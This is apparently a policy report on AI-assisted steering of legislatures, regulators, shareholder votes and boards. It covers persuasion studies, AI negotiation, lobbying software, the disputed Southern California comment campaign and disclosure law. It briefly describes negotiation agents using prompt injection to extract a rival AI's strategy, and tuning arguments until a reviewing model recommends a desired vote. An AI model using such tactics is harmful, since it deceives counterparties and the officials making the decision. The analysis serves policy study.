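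Knowledge may protect decision-makers a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Having staff should help more, because a minister's office can spend a week on a briefing and call the other side. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, but they were chatting for 14 minutes with nobody to ask and no reason to check.

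Other differences favour the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their participants talked to strangers, and that people may be more easily moved by someone they know. An AI system has no such relationships, but a lobbyist who has known a committee's staff for ten years can send them a briefing that an AI system wrote. The experiments couldn't test that combination, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human persuaders' messages. AI persuasion seems more likely to reach a regulator through such a lobbyist than through a chatbot that contacts officials on its own.

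### Bargaining with people and with other machines

Bargaining can succeed when argument fails, because nobody has to change what they want. The early landmark for AI was Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

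In the board game Diplomacy, Cicero predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far. It chose its own moves and the moves it would seek from its partners, then used a language model to write messages that fitted this plan. A stakeholder model combined with a system for writing letters would work in much the same way. In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, most of whom did not know that one of the players was a machine. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

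Cicero's success shows that a machine can negotiate with several competing people, at least when everyone can see what there is to win. Every Diplomacy player wants territory, and the board shows who has it, whereas the people who score actors for a stakeholder model spend most of their effort finding out what each one wants. The players were also anonymous, so breaking a promise had few consequences after the game, but a trade negotiator will face the same governments next year. Cicero's score doesn't separate negotiating skill from tactical skill either, and a strong tactician could win many games with ordinary diplomacy.

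Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues later organised a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and dominant ones claimed more of what was available, roughly as research on human negotiators would predict. Some entrants also used *prompt injection*, meaning text designed to make the other side's AI follow new instructions, such as to reveal its bargaining strategy. This could work very well against a ministry that had handed its correspondence to an AI system, though it would be useless against a human diplomat.

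The agents negotiated in pairs, so the competition can't show whether an AI system could hold together a coalition of ten governments. They also had no constituents to answer to. A human negotiator who accepts a deal may still fail to get it approved by a parliament or board, and a rejected deal wouldn't steer the institution's decision.

### Aims that nobody assigned

In all of these experiments, people chose the AI's goal. Researchers set the stance that the persuasive chatbots argued for, Kreps and Kriner told GPT-3 what letters to write, and Meta built Cicero to win. None of the experiments shows an AI agent moving a group's decision towards a goal that its user didn't set.

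Hackenburg and colleagues cite research indicating that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views, even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. They also point out that the companies that build these systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. If every side in a dispute used the same model, that choice might matter more than anything the sides did themselves. The influence would then serve the company's aims, and users might never find out.

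An experiment on groups would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give hundreds of committees the same decision and assign each committee one of two AI models at random, with neutral instructions such as to summarise the discussion. If committees with one model chose a particular option more often, the model influenced the decision, though perhaps only through an unintended slant in its summaries. To show that it was pursuing an aim, the researchers would have to change the circumstances, for instance by having somebody raise a new objection, and see whether the model found another way to reach the same result.

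Such an experiment needs a lot of people, because each committee makes only one decision. Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent in how often committees choose an option would take nearly 400 committees with each model, or almost 4,000 people in groups of five. The persuasion experiments had more participants than that, so an experiment of this size is feasible with volunteers. It would be impossible with real boards or cabinets, where researchers would have to rely on records of what the AI system wrote and what the members did next.

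## What has been observed in legislatures, agencies and shareholder votes

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from vendors' descriptions, journalists' investigations, leaked files and vote counts. It shows fairly clearly that lobbyists use software to choose whom to approach and to send messages in bulk, but rarely that the software changed a decision, because other pressures usually favored the same outcome.

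### Software that maps legislators

Lobbyists can now use software to build stakeholder tables. Quorum's *Stakeholder Mapping in 2026* (2026), a guide to the company's lobbying software, tells clients to tag each lawmaker as a champion, neutral or detractor on each issue. POLITICO Pro's *Map Your Champions and Influence Outcomes in Congress* advertises scores for how active each member is in a policy area. Bloomberg Government's *AI for Government Relations* describes a tool that answers plain-English questions about which members and staff matter on an issue and who is aligned with whom.

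These products collect rough versions of the scores that experts used to supply in interviews.

| Product | Position | Salience | Clout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Champion, neutral or detractor | Public statements, district data, meetings | Committee seniority, bills sponsored, votes, campaign contributions |
| POLITICO Pro | Not part of the score | Number of bills, time spent on the issue | Progress of the member's bills |
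| Bloomberg Government | Alignment on each issue | Not described | Networks of influence |

POLITICO Pro's score measures activity, so a member who actively opposes a client's cause could score as high as one who champions it. Quorum's AI assistant, Quincy, can summarise a lawmaker's votes, bills and past meetings before staff choose a tag. It can also list the high-priority people nobody has contacted in 60 days. That list depends on staff recording their meetings, which Quorum suggests they do within 24 hours. Quorum warns that users tend to overrate the influence of famous lawmakers and underrate that of the staff who run the process.

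None of the three companies describes calculating the outcome. A client who has tagged every member of a committee can count the votes, but has to work out alone which members are pivotal. Quorum advises that lobbyists have the most room to make progress with neutrals, but this is good advice only if the neutrals can change the result. On a committee of 20, 13 firm champions are already a majority, so winning over every neutral would not change the result.

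FiscalNote, another large vendor, advertised in its early years that its software could predict the fate of legislation with 94 per cent accuracy. That figure means little unless the reader knows which bills it covers. A forecaster who always predicted failure would have been right about 97.5 per cent of the AI-related bills in Congress that the PolicyCast researchers found, and one who always predicted success would do well on bills that reach a final vote.

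Bloomberg Government warns that general-purpose chatbots can invent facts and expose a client's strategy. The warning is true, but it also helps Bloomberg Government sell its own product. The company recommends leaving strategy and relationships to people. None of these vendors offers a test of whether clients who use the software win more often than similar clients who don't.

Quorum also treats emails from constituents as data about a lawmaker. In its example, a senator who has received 2,000 emails on an issue belongs in a different place on the map from one who has received none. Fake constituent emails would mislead rival lobbyists as well as the senator.

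### The Southern California emails

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers a sales target for zero-emission models of 30 per cent in 2027, rising to 90 per cent by 2036. Residents could still have bought gas appliances, but according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have paid between $50 and $500 for each one they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths.

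The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas items on its agenda usually attract fewer than ten written comments. On 6 June it rejected the rules by seven votes to five, then agreed by seven to four to consider weaker ones.

The source of the emails became widely known in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times published an investigation based on public records. The investigation, which GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced them to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired the company.

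Klink had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said he had wanted "real emails from real voters", quickly, and that CiviClick had guaranteed results. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. That is roughly one email for every 25 people contacted, a plausible rate for an honest campaign, though it doesn't show that the campaign was honest.

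Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink's team started a second round and, Klink said, got three times as many emails as before.

Klink wrongly said that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that new buildings would have had to be all-electric. He may have been thinking of an earlier draft when he made the second claim, since the district softened its proposal several times. If CiviClick's appeals described the rules the same way, some of the genuine emails were objections to rules that the board wasn't voting on.

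### Who sent the emails, and who paid

The district's staff were suspicious of the emails and contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. These figures come from Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the news site Canary Media.

Later accounts made this result sound stronger. The Sierra Club's press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says that "several individuals" had denied writing. A group of California local government associations wrote to the legislature that "many" had. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation.

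Three people are enough to justify an investigation but not to estimate how many emails were forged. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, the true share of forgeries could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone whose name has been misused has more reason to answer. Among the 172 people contacted, the number of forgeries could be anywhere from three to 170. The district called the check inconclusive.

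Some of the other evidence is suggestive. Takemura reports that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Many messages also came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, but this is weak evidence because a legitimate service that sends emails for its users might do the same.

Whether AI wrote the emails is also in dispute. The Los Angeles Times initially said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later told the newspaper and Canary Media that CiviClick had used none, although it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Futurism reports that the company advertises an AI message generator that automatically varies the wording. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. Personalising 20,000 emails is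 the kind of work people now give to a language model, but templates and mail-merge software could also have done it.

Klink hasn't said who paid for the emails. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra's subsidiary, the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), opposed the rules. That gives investigators a reason to ask about the company, but nobody has published a record of it paying for the emails.

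### Whether the emails changed the vote

Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting a successful campaign in a paid article. Unnamed insiders at the district, who had less reason to exaggerate, told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The district's spokeswoman said she couldn't comment on whether the campaign had influenced the members.

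Clevinger also said that the campaign had won "by one vote", which understates the margin. Twelve of the 13 members voted, and the rules failed seven to five. If one opponent had switched sides, the rules would still have failed on a six-six tie. The emails decided the outcome only if they changed at least two votes, or one if the missing member would have voted yes.

The members who voted no had plenty of other reasons. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue the board if it restricted gas appliances. More than 200 people signed up to speak at the meeting. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written by a supporter of the rules at a UCLA law institute, describes realtors, restaurant owners and city officials complaining about the cost.

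Most of the opponents whose reasons are on record also talked about cost. Riverside's mayor, Patricia Lock Dawson, said that Californians were struggling and that poverty was a health issue too. Three days later, Supervisor V. Manuel Perez cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in a statement, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, 2025). Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda came closest to describing the kind of pressure that emails create when he said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town", but he could have heard that in person. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so the emails may have mattered to members who never mentioned them.

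The best evidence would be a record of how each member planned to vote before the first round of emails. Without one, it is unclear whether the campaign decided the vote or the board would have made the same decision anyway.

### Modelling or volume

Klink said the campaign concentrated on Riverside and San Bernardino counties, where builders are putting up new homes and the rules would have raised prices. All four board members from those counties voted no. The campaign may have swayed them, or they may have been opposed from the start, since officials from the same area also testified against the rules.

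Klink also praised CiviClick for understanding how the board works. Most of its members are county or city politicians appointed to it by other bodies, so they worry about voters in their home counties and cities. According to Klink, the company knew which local people would respond to the message. That is a prediction about the public, and nothing published suggests that Klink or CiviClick also scored the 13 board members, forecast the vote or looked for pivotal actors. The campaign relied on the number of emails, with some geographical targeting, to convince members that many of their voters cared about the issue.

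Other parts of the opposition look more like coalition building. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and Floodlight found that a coalition including SoCalGas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to take part. Peggy Huang, a council member from Yorba Linda, spoke against the rules at the meeting, and Rodriguez, her colleague on the council, voted against them. A politician may well listen more closely to a colleague than to 1,000 similar emails. There is no sign that this effort needed AI, since a lobbyist could have organised it by phoning city councils.

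### Investigations and similar campaigns

Environmental groups first called for a criminal investigation in February 2026. Their press release, published by CleanTechnica as *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, also announced a site, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where residents can search for their names among the comments and report any they didn't send. The site could collect far more than five replies, though mostly from people with a complaint.

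In March, 22 state and local elected officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. The case affected legislation sooner. The senator who introduced SB 1159, the bill on AI and public participation, cited the emails as a reason for it. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists it as law from 30 September 2026. Legislators may have had good reasons to support the bill, but the account they received was more certain than the evidence justified. The senator's statement described the 20,000 comments as AI-generated, three months after Clevinger's denial appeared in print.

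The evidence of forgery is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering similar rules. The Bay Area Council, a business group, organised a campaign through a platform called Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said emails were sent in their names without their consent. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

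*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the software company sent at least 85 emails. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rules by a year. Green reports that regulators had taken note of local opposition, but this doesn't separate the effect of the emails from that of genuine complaints about cost. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026, and the Council didn't answer questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the disputed emails to 2025, so the donation came after at least some of them.

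A case in North Carolina came to light when two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. Exchanges like these show whether a real person is behind a letter, unlike the reply counts in the experiment with state legislators. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and green regulations now often attract large volumes of automated comments.

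### Profiles of members of Congress

A foreign government might want to map a legislature for the same reasons as a lobbyist. In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University wrote in the New York Times about leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents reportedly show that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. They also describe a system that uses AI to write messages tailored to individuals and post them from realistic fake accounts. GoLaxy disputed the article's claims.

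A legislator's profile could supply some of the scores for a stakeholder model, but the reports don't describe GoLaxy forecasting votes or searching for pivotal members. The 117 profiled members are about 22 per cent of Congress, which might be enough for a close vote if the rest vote along party lines, but far too few otherwise. Companies also exaggerate in documents they write for customers. The GoLaxy documents reportedly cover operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, but no published account shows the system reaching a member of Congress or changing a vote.

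AI developers can also observe such operations through what users ask their models to do. In a June 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI described an operation whose members posed as journalists and analysts. The material they processed with ChatGPT included a letter to a US senator about a nomination to the administration. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the letter.

Most of the influence operations in these reports target the public instead. In 2025, for example, Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. Claude wrote some of the posts and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share what real users had written. These reports are good evidence of what a user was trying to do, but the developer usually can't see whether an official read the message. Developers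 also see only their own services, so the reports don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

### Counting votes on a share register

Shareholder votes suit a stakeholder model better than almost any other decision. A share usually carries one vote, so an analyst can measure influence from ownership records. In the United States, large investment managers publish their holdings every quarter, and funds publish how they voted at past meetings. However, the holdings are weeks old when published, and many smaller owners are never named.

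Suppose a company's shareholders are about to vote on a merger, which needs a majority of the votes cast. Some funds follow the advice of a *proxy adviser*, a firm that recommends how investors should vote. Small shareholders own 30 per cent of the company, but most of them won't vote.

| Shareholder | Votes, as % of all shares | Expected vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founding family | 22 | For |
| Small shareholders who vote | 9 | 6 for, 3 against |
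| Activist fund | 8 | Against |
| Pension fund | 6 | Against |
| Index fund A | 12 | Undecided |
| Index fund B | 9 | Undecided |
| Funds that follow the adviser | 13 | Undecided |

The merger needs more than 39.5 of the 79 votes and starts with 28. Index fund A would bring it to 40 and the adviser's followers would bring it to 41, so opponents have to win both to block it. Index fund B can't change the result whatever the others do, although it has more votes than the activist that started the dispute.

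This depends on a forecast of how the small shareholders will vote. If they split five to four instead of six to three, the merger starts with 27 votes. With index fund A in favour and the adviser against, it would have 39 votes before index fund B chose. That shift of one per cent of the company's shares would let index fund B, whose vote would otherwise not matter, decide the result.

Companies and activists hire firms called *proxy solicitors* to do this work. A solicitor identifies the shareholders, looks up each fund's voting policy and record, predicts what the advisers will recommend and estimates how many small shareholders will vote. It then contacts investors and updates its count as votes arrive. Investors can change their votes until the meeting, so even the last day's count can differ from the final result.

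The 2017 shareholder vote at Procter & Gamble was too close for any forecast to have called reliably. The activist investor Nelson Peltz wanted a seat on the board, and on the day of the meeting the company announced that he had lost. A month later, independent inspectors put him ahead by about 43,000 votes, at a company with more than two billion shares. Their final count put him narrowly behind again, but the company gave him a seat anyway.

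An activist doesn't need many shares if it can identify the investors whose votes could decide the outcome. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil and won three seats on its board, with support from some of the largest index fund managers. Those managers also had their own worries about Exxon's returns and strategy.

The evidence for the influence of proxy advisers is better than for any of the email campaigns. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen, 2016) compares companies on either side of a cut-off in the rules of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest adviser. Companies just on one side got closer scrutiny and more negative recommendations than nearly identical companies on the other. The paper estimates that a negative recommendation reduced support for executives' pay by about 25 percentage points. An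 adviser can therefore be pivotal without owning any shares. However, votes on pay are usually advisory, and investors may rely less on an adviser in votes on mergers.

### AI in place of proxy advisers

Some large investors are now replacing proxy advisers. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, would stop using them for its votes at US companies and instead use an internal AI system called Proxy IQ to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, had already said it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations from 2027.

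This could make votes harder to forecast. In the merger example, anyone who knew the adviser's recommendation could predict 13 points of the vote. If each of the funds casting those votes had its own AI system and its own instructions, a solicitor would have to predict each fund's vote separately. But if many funds built their systems on the same few language models, they might vote together again, and solicitors would have no published recommendation from which to predict it.

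Companies and activists could also prepare for an AI reader by running a draft of their case through a similar model and rewriting it until the model recommends the vote they want. That would be much easier than rehearsing on a simulated minister, because the real audience would also be an AI model. It would work only to the extent that the fund's managers accept the system's recommendations.

The use of AI in the voting process is documented, but so far there is no public evidence that it has changed the result of a vote. Researchers should be able to look for an effect on JPMorgan's own votes by comparing its record before and after the switch with the records of funds that kept their advisers.

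### Inside the boardroom

Board decisions are much harder to study than shareholder votes. Directors rarely state their positions in public, minutes are short and confidential, and directors often settle disagreements before the meeting. Outsiders usually see the discussion only if a lawsuit forces the company to hand over its records.

A rare exception is *What do boards really do?* (2013), in which Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach analysed detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always predicted that the board would agree with the chief executive would have been right about nearly every decision, without assessing individual directors.

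The boards considered only one option in 99 per cent of the matters they discussed. Whoever chose that option had more control over the agenda than the designers of the flying club's ballot, who had to let members vote between alternatives. The companies had heavy state ownership, and boards elsewhere may be more independent. Where boards work this way, someone who wanted to steer a decision would do better to influence the executives who prepare the proposal than to lobby 11 directors. If those executives used an AI system to compare the options, it could affect the decision before any director saw the papers, and the minutes would record only that the board had agreed.

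## What existing rules require people to disclose

Disclosure forms revealed neither the Southern California email campaign, which journalists uncovered through public records, nor the GoLaxy profiles, which were leaked. To expose this kind of steering, a form would have to show who the client was, which decision-makers the campaign targeted, and whether anyone used a stakeholder model to choose them. Existing rules often require disclosure of the client, sometimes of the targets, and almost never of the model's use.

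| Rule | Client | People targeted | Use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Yes | Only the chamber or agency | No |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Yes | Often by name | Only if the filer describes it |
| EU Transparency Register | Yes | Partly, through officials' lists of meetings | No |
| EU political advertising rules | Yes, for paid advertising | Groups targeted online | Yes, if AI targeted or delivered the advertisement |
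| US proxy filings | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | No | No | Only for elections and referendums |

### Lobbying reports in the United States

Suppose a chemical company pays a consultancy $60,000 to model a Senate committee. The model identifies one senator as pivotal, and the company sends a lobbying firm to meet that senator. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires the lobbying firm to register and report every quarter. Each report must list the client, the lobbyists, the issues and bills, the income, and the houses of Congress and federal agencies that the firm contacted (*Disclosure of Lobbying Activities*, U.S. Code, 2021). The public would learn that the firm had lobbied the Senate about the bill, but not which senator it met. The firm also doesn't have to state which side the client was on, so Kim and colleagues had to infer many positions.

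The Act covers modelling in one sense, because its definition of lobbying activities includes planning and research intended for use in contacts with officials. But this matters only for adding up time and money, and nobody has to describe the research. The consultancy would file nothing, because a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and its staff never speak to the senator. If the company also had its own lobbyists, it would report the $60,000 only as part of a quarterly total rounded to the nearest $10,000.

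When several companies hire lobbyists through a coalition, the form lists the coalition as the client. It has to name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or controlling the lobbying, so a company that only contributes money can stay unnamed. Even when a member meets both conditions, a public membership list can usually replace the entry on the form.

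Twice a year, lobbyists report their political contributions of $200 or more, so filings name some officials. A researcher could check whether the money went to members who looked pivotal on a bill. A match would be only weak evidence, since lobbyists give to many politicians for many reasons.

The reports also arrive late. A lobbyist who met the senator on 2 January would have until 20 April to report the meeting, and the committee might have voted by then. Written comments in a public proceeding don't count as lobbying contacts, so a firm could flood a federal agency with comments without reporting them under this Act. The Act didn't apply to the Southern California emails, because it covers only lobbying of federal officials.

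Lobbyists who file reports seem to be mostly honest. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 per cent of all quarterly reports. However, GAO isn't required to look for people who should have registered but didn't, and lobbyists aren't required to keep supporting documents. For the years 2016 to 2025, congressional officials referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to prosecutors, and lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 per cent of those cases by December 2025.

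### Foreign clients

If the client were a foreign government, the public would learn much more. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires a foreign government's agents in the United States to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and describe their political activities every six months. The department's form has spaces for the date, method and purpose of each contact and the person contacted, so a reader could often find the senator's name. The Act's definition of an agent also includes political consultants who advise a foreign client, so it might cover a firm that builds the model and never meets an official, though the firm could argue that analysis alone isn't political activity.

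Lobbyists for a foreign company can often register under the 1995 Act instead of the 1938 Act if no foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary, and then they don't have to list individual contacts. The 1938 Act also covers only what agents do inside the United States, so GoLaxy's staff in Beijing could profile members of Congress without registering. A company running a covert operation for a foreign state would be unlikely to register anyway. In February 2025 the US attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the 1938 Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which lowers the risk of prosecution for not registering.

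### Lobbying and advertising in Europe

The EU's Transparency Register, which the Parliament, Council and Commission run jointly, lists lobbyists with their clients, their estimated spending and the EU proposals they work on. It covers people who commission research or organise campaigns as well as those who attend meetings, but registrants don't have to describe their methods. Commissioners and members of the European Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists separately. A journalist can sometimes combine the two sources to work out whom a client approached.

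This system doesn't cover national governments. The car maker that wanted Ireland's support for a ten-year delay would lobby in Dublin, under Irish law, which is stricter. Since 2015, lobbyists there have had to file a return every four months naming the officials they contacted, the subject and the result they wanted. An environmental group could read the return and learn that the car maker had lobbied Ireland and what it had asked for. The group wouldn't see the model, but it could probably guess why the car maker had chosen Ireland.

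The EU's newest disclosure rules, which have applied since October 2025, cover political advertising. They define it to include paid messages "liable and designed to influence" a legislative or regulatory process, as well as an election, so they also cover some lobbying. Publishers must label each advertisement with its sponsor and the process it concerns. Service providers must keep records for seven years, and journalists and researchers can request them free of charge.

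For online advertisements that use personal data, whoever controls the data must also disclose which groups the advertisement targeted, how those groups were selected and whether AI was used. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring disclosure of a stakeholder model. It also requires explicit consent to use the data and bans profiling based on political opinions. A company that aimed an online advertisement at 12 legislators because of their scored positions on a bill would probably break the law, since those positions are political opinions.

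These rules are much harder to apply to the private parts of a campaign. Publishers must label advertisements, but a letter to a minister has no publisher. A company that writes and sends its own messages is also exempt from most of the transparency duties, though not from the limits on targeting. Read literally, those limits might apply to an email tailored to one legislator, but a court would have to interpret "advertisement" very broadly. The rules also cover only processes that lead to binding decisions of general application, such as a new emissions standard, and so exclude the approval of a single merger.

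It is unclear whether a modelling consultancy counts as a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists political consultancies as providers but treats an agency that only advises on campaign strategy as probably exempt, provided it has no direct influence on the content. The exemption does not cover anyone who makes strategic decisions intended to affect a campaign's aims or effectiveness. A consultant who tells a client to concentrate on Ireland is giving strategic advice, but if the client follows it closely enough, the consultant is in effect making the decision.

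Data protection law could reveal more than any of these. In the EU, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and an analyst's scores for a minister's position and influence are personal data. But the minister would have to know which firm to ask. Firms that get personal data from someone other than the person it describes are also supposed to inform that person, but there are exceptions, including when this would take disproportionate effort.

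### Shareholders and directors

US securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to report it, and to describe any plans for the company if they want to influence control. Engine No. 1's stake in ExxonMobil was far below that level, but the fund still had to file its campaign materials because it was asking other shareholders for proxies (the authority to vote their shares). Such filings identify who is behind the campaign, any paid proxy solicitor and the expected cost, but they don't include the solicitor's forecast of how each investor will vote.

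Under a long-standing exemption, someone other than the company can solicit up to ten shareholders without filing a proxy statement. Congress and the regulators had good reason to leave small conversations alone, but the exemption suits a campaign that follows a stakeholder model unusually well, because such a model is built to find the few people who matter. In the merger example, opponents had to win over index fund A and most of the funds that followed the proxy adviser. If nine managers ran the funds that followed the adviser, the opponents could approach all ten investors without filing a proxy statement.

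Disclosure rules for directors' decisions are weaker still. An outsider with few or no shares can lobby 11 directors about a factory closure without making a securities filing, even if a model chose the order in which to call them. Directors owe duties to the company and could face legal action for taking a bribe or hiding a conflict of interest, but those duties don't generally require them to tell shareholders who pressured them.

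### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. To break the ban, an AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

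A system that invented letters from thousands of motorists might meet those conditions, but an accurate letter to a pivotal minister wouldn't, however carefully a model chose the minister. To find harm, a court would have to link the deception to the minister's decision and the decision to somebody's injury or loss. Such a link is possible, since delaying pollution rules can kill people, but it would be hard to prove for one vote among many. The ban also doesn't require anyone to report anything, so it helps only after somebody has discovered the deception.

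The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. Neither a parliament's vote on a bill nor a board's vote on a merger is an election or referendum. According to the Act's preamble, the category protects citizens' right to vote. The Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), likewise require that a system be "specifically intended to have an effect on the electorate's choice or turnout". A parliament's election of a prime minister is a harder case because it is an election in ordinary language, but "electorate" suggests the Commission had the public in mind. Shareholders' elections of directors are probably outside the category too. The EU's advertising rules explicitly exclude privately organised ballots, though the AI Act has no equivalent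 sentence.

Most stakeholder models would also fail a second test, because the category excludes systems whose output doesn't directly reach the people being influenced, and these models' scores go to the consultant, not the senator. European Partnership for Democracy reports that the draft guidelines list monitoring elected officials among the excluded uses. It wants the Commission to include analytical systems that feed directly into efforts to influence voters. That change would cover models used to influence elections, but not those used to influence parliaments.

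Combining the model with a message writer could change the answer to the second test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats linked AI agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by putting the voter scores in one program and the persuasive chatbot in another. The purpose would still have to be on the Act's exhaustive list. The Commission can add uses to the list under certain conditions, and could try to add influencing legislative votes.

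The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as campaign software. For AI inside other regulated products, they start in August 2028. Even then, the main public record will be a database that lists systems, their providers and their purposes, but not private clients or the people targeted.

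### The code of practice and developers' own rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering institutional steering. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, and it mentions high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. A developer that signs the code has to evaluate the model, set its own criteria for acceptable risk and report to the EU's AI Office. This could reveal that a model is good at manipulating officials, but not that a particular client had used it to manipulate one.

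Developers' usage policies differ on whether lobbying is acceptable. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, the ban would stop a charity from using ChatGPT to draft an honest letter to a senator, so it seems too broad to enforce consistently. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. Under the narrower rule, a company could openly lobby a regulator with Claude's help but couldn't impersonate residents. This rule is closer to the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, although it doesn't cover secret but truthful campaigns.

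The companies' safety frameworks, which set the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards, also differ on persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its 2023 framework but dropped the category in April 2025, leaving persuasion largely to usage policies and monitoring. Anthropic's framework at the time had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

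A capability threshold may be the wrong way to address this problem, because finding the pivotal member of a ten-person committee takes little capability, and a letter written to persuade that member can be quite ordinary. Usage rules are more relevant, but only the developer can check whether a customer has followed them, and nobody can check this for open-weight models.

### Whether to require more

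The case for wider disclosure is strongest for the names of the officials contacted and the result the client wanted. Opponents could then answer the argument before the vote, if the report appeared in time. Irish lobbyists already supply this information, so it can be collected. Also disclosing the consultancy that chose the targets would show when several apparently separate groups were following the same plan.

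In the United States, the main objection is constitutional. The First Amendment protects speech, association and the right to petition the government, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act states that it doesn't interfere with these rights. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), but only after narrowing it to direct communication with Congress. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court ruled that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP to hand over its membership list. These cases suggest that a duty to report meetings with senators would be much easier to defend than a duty to publish private analysis that isn't shared with them.

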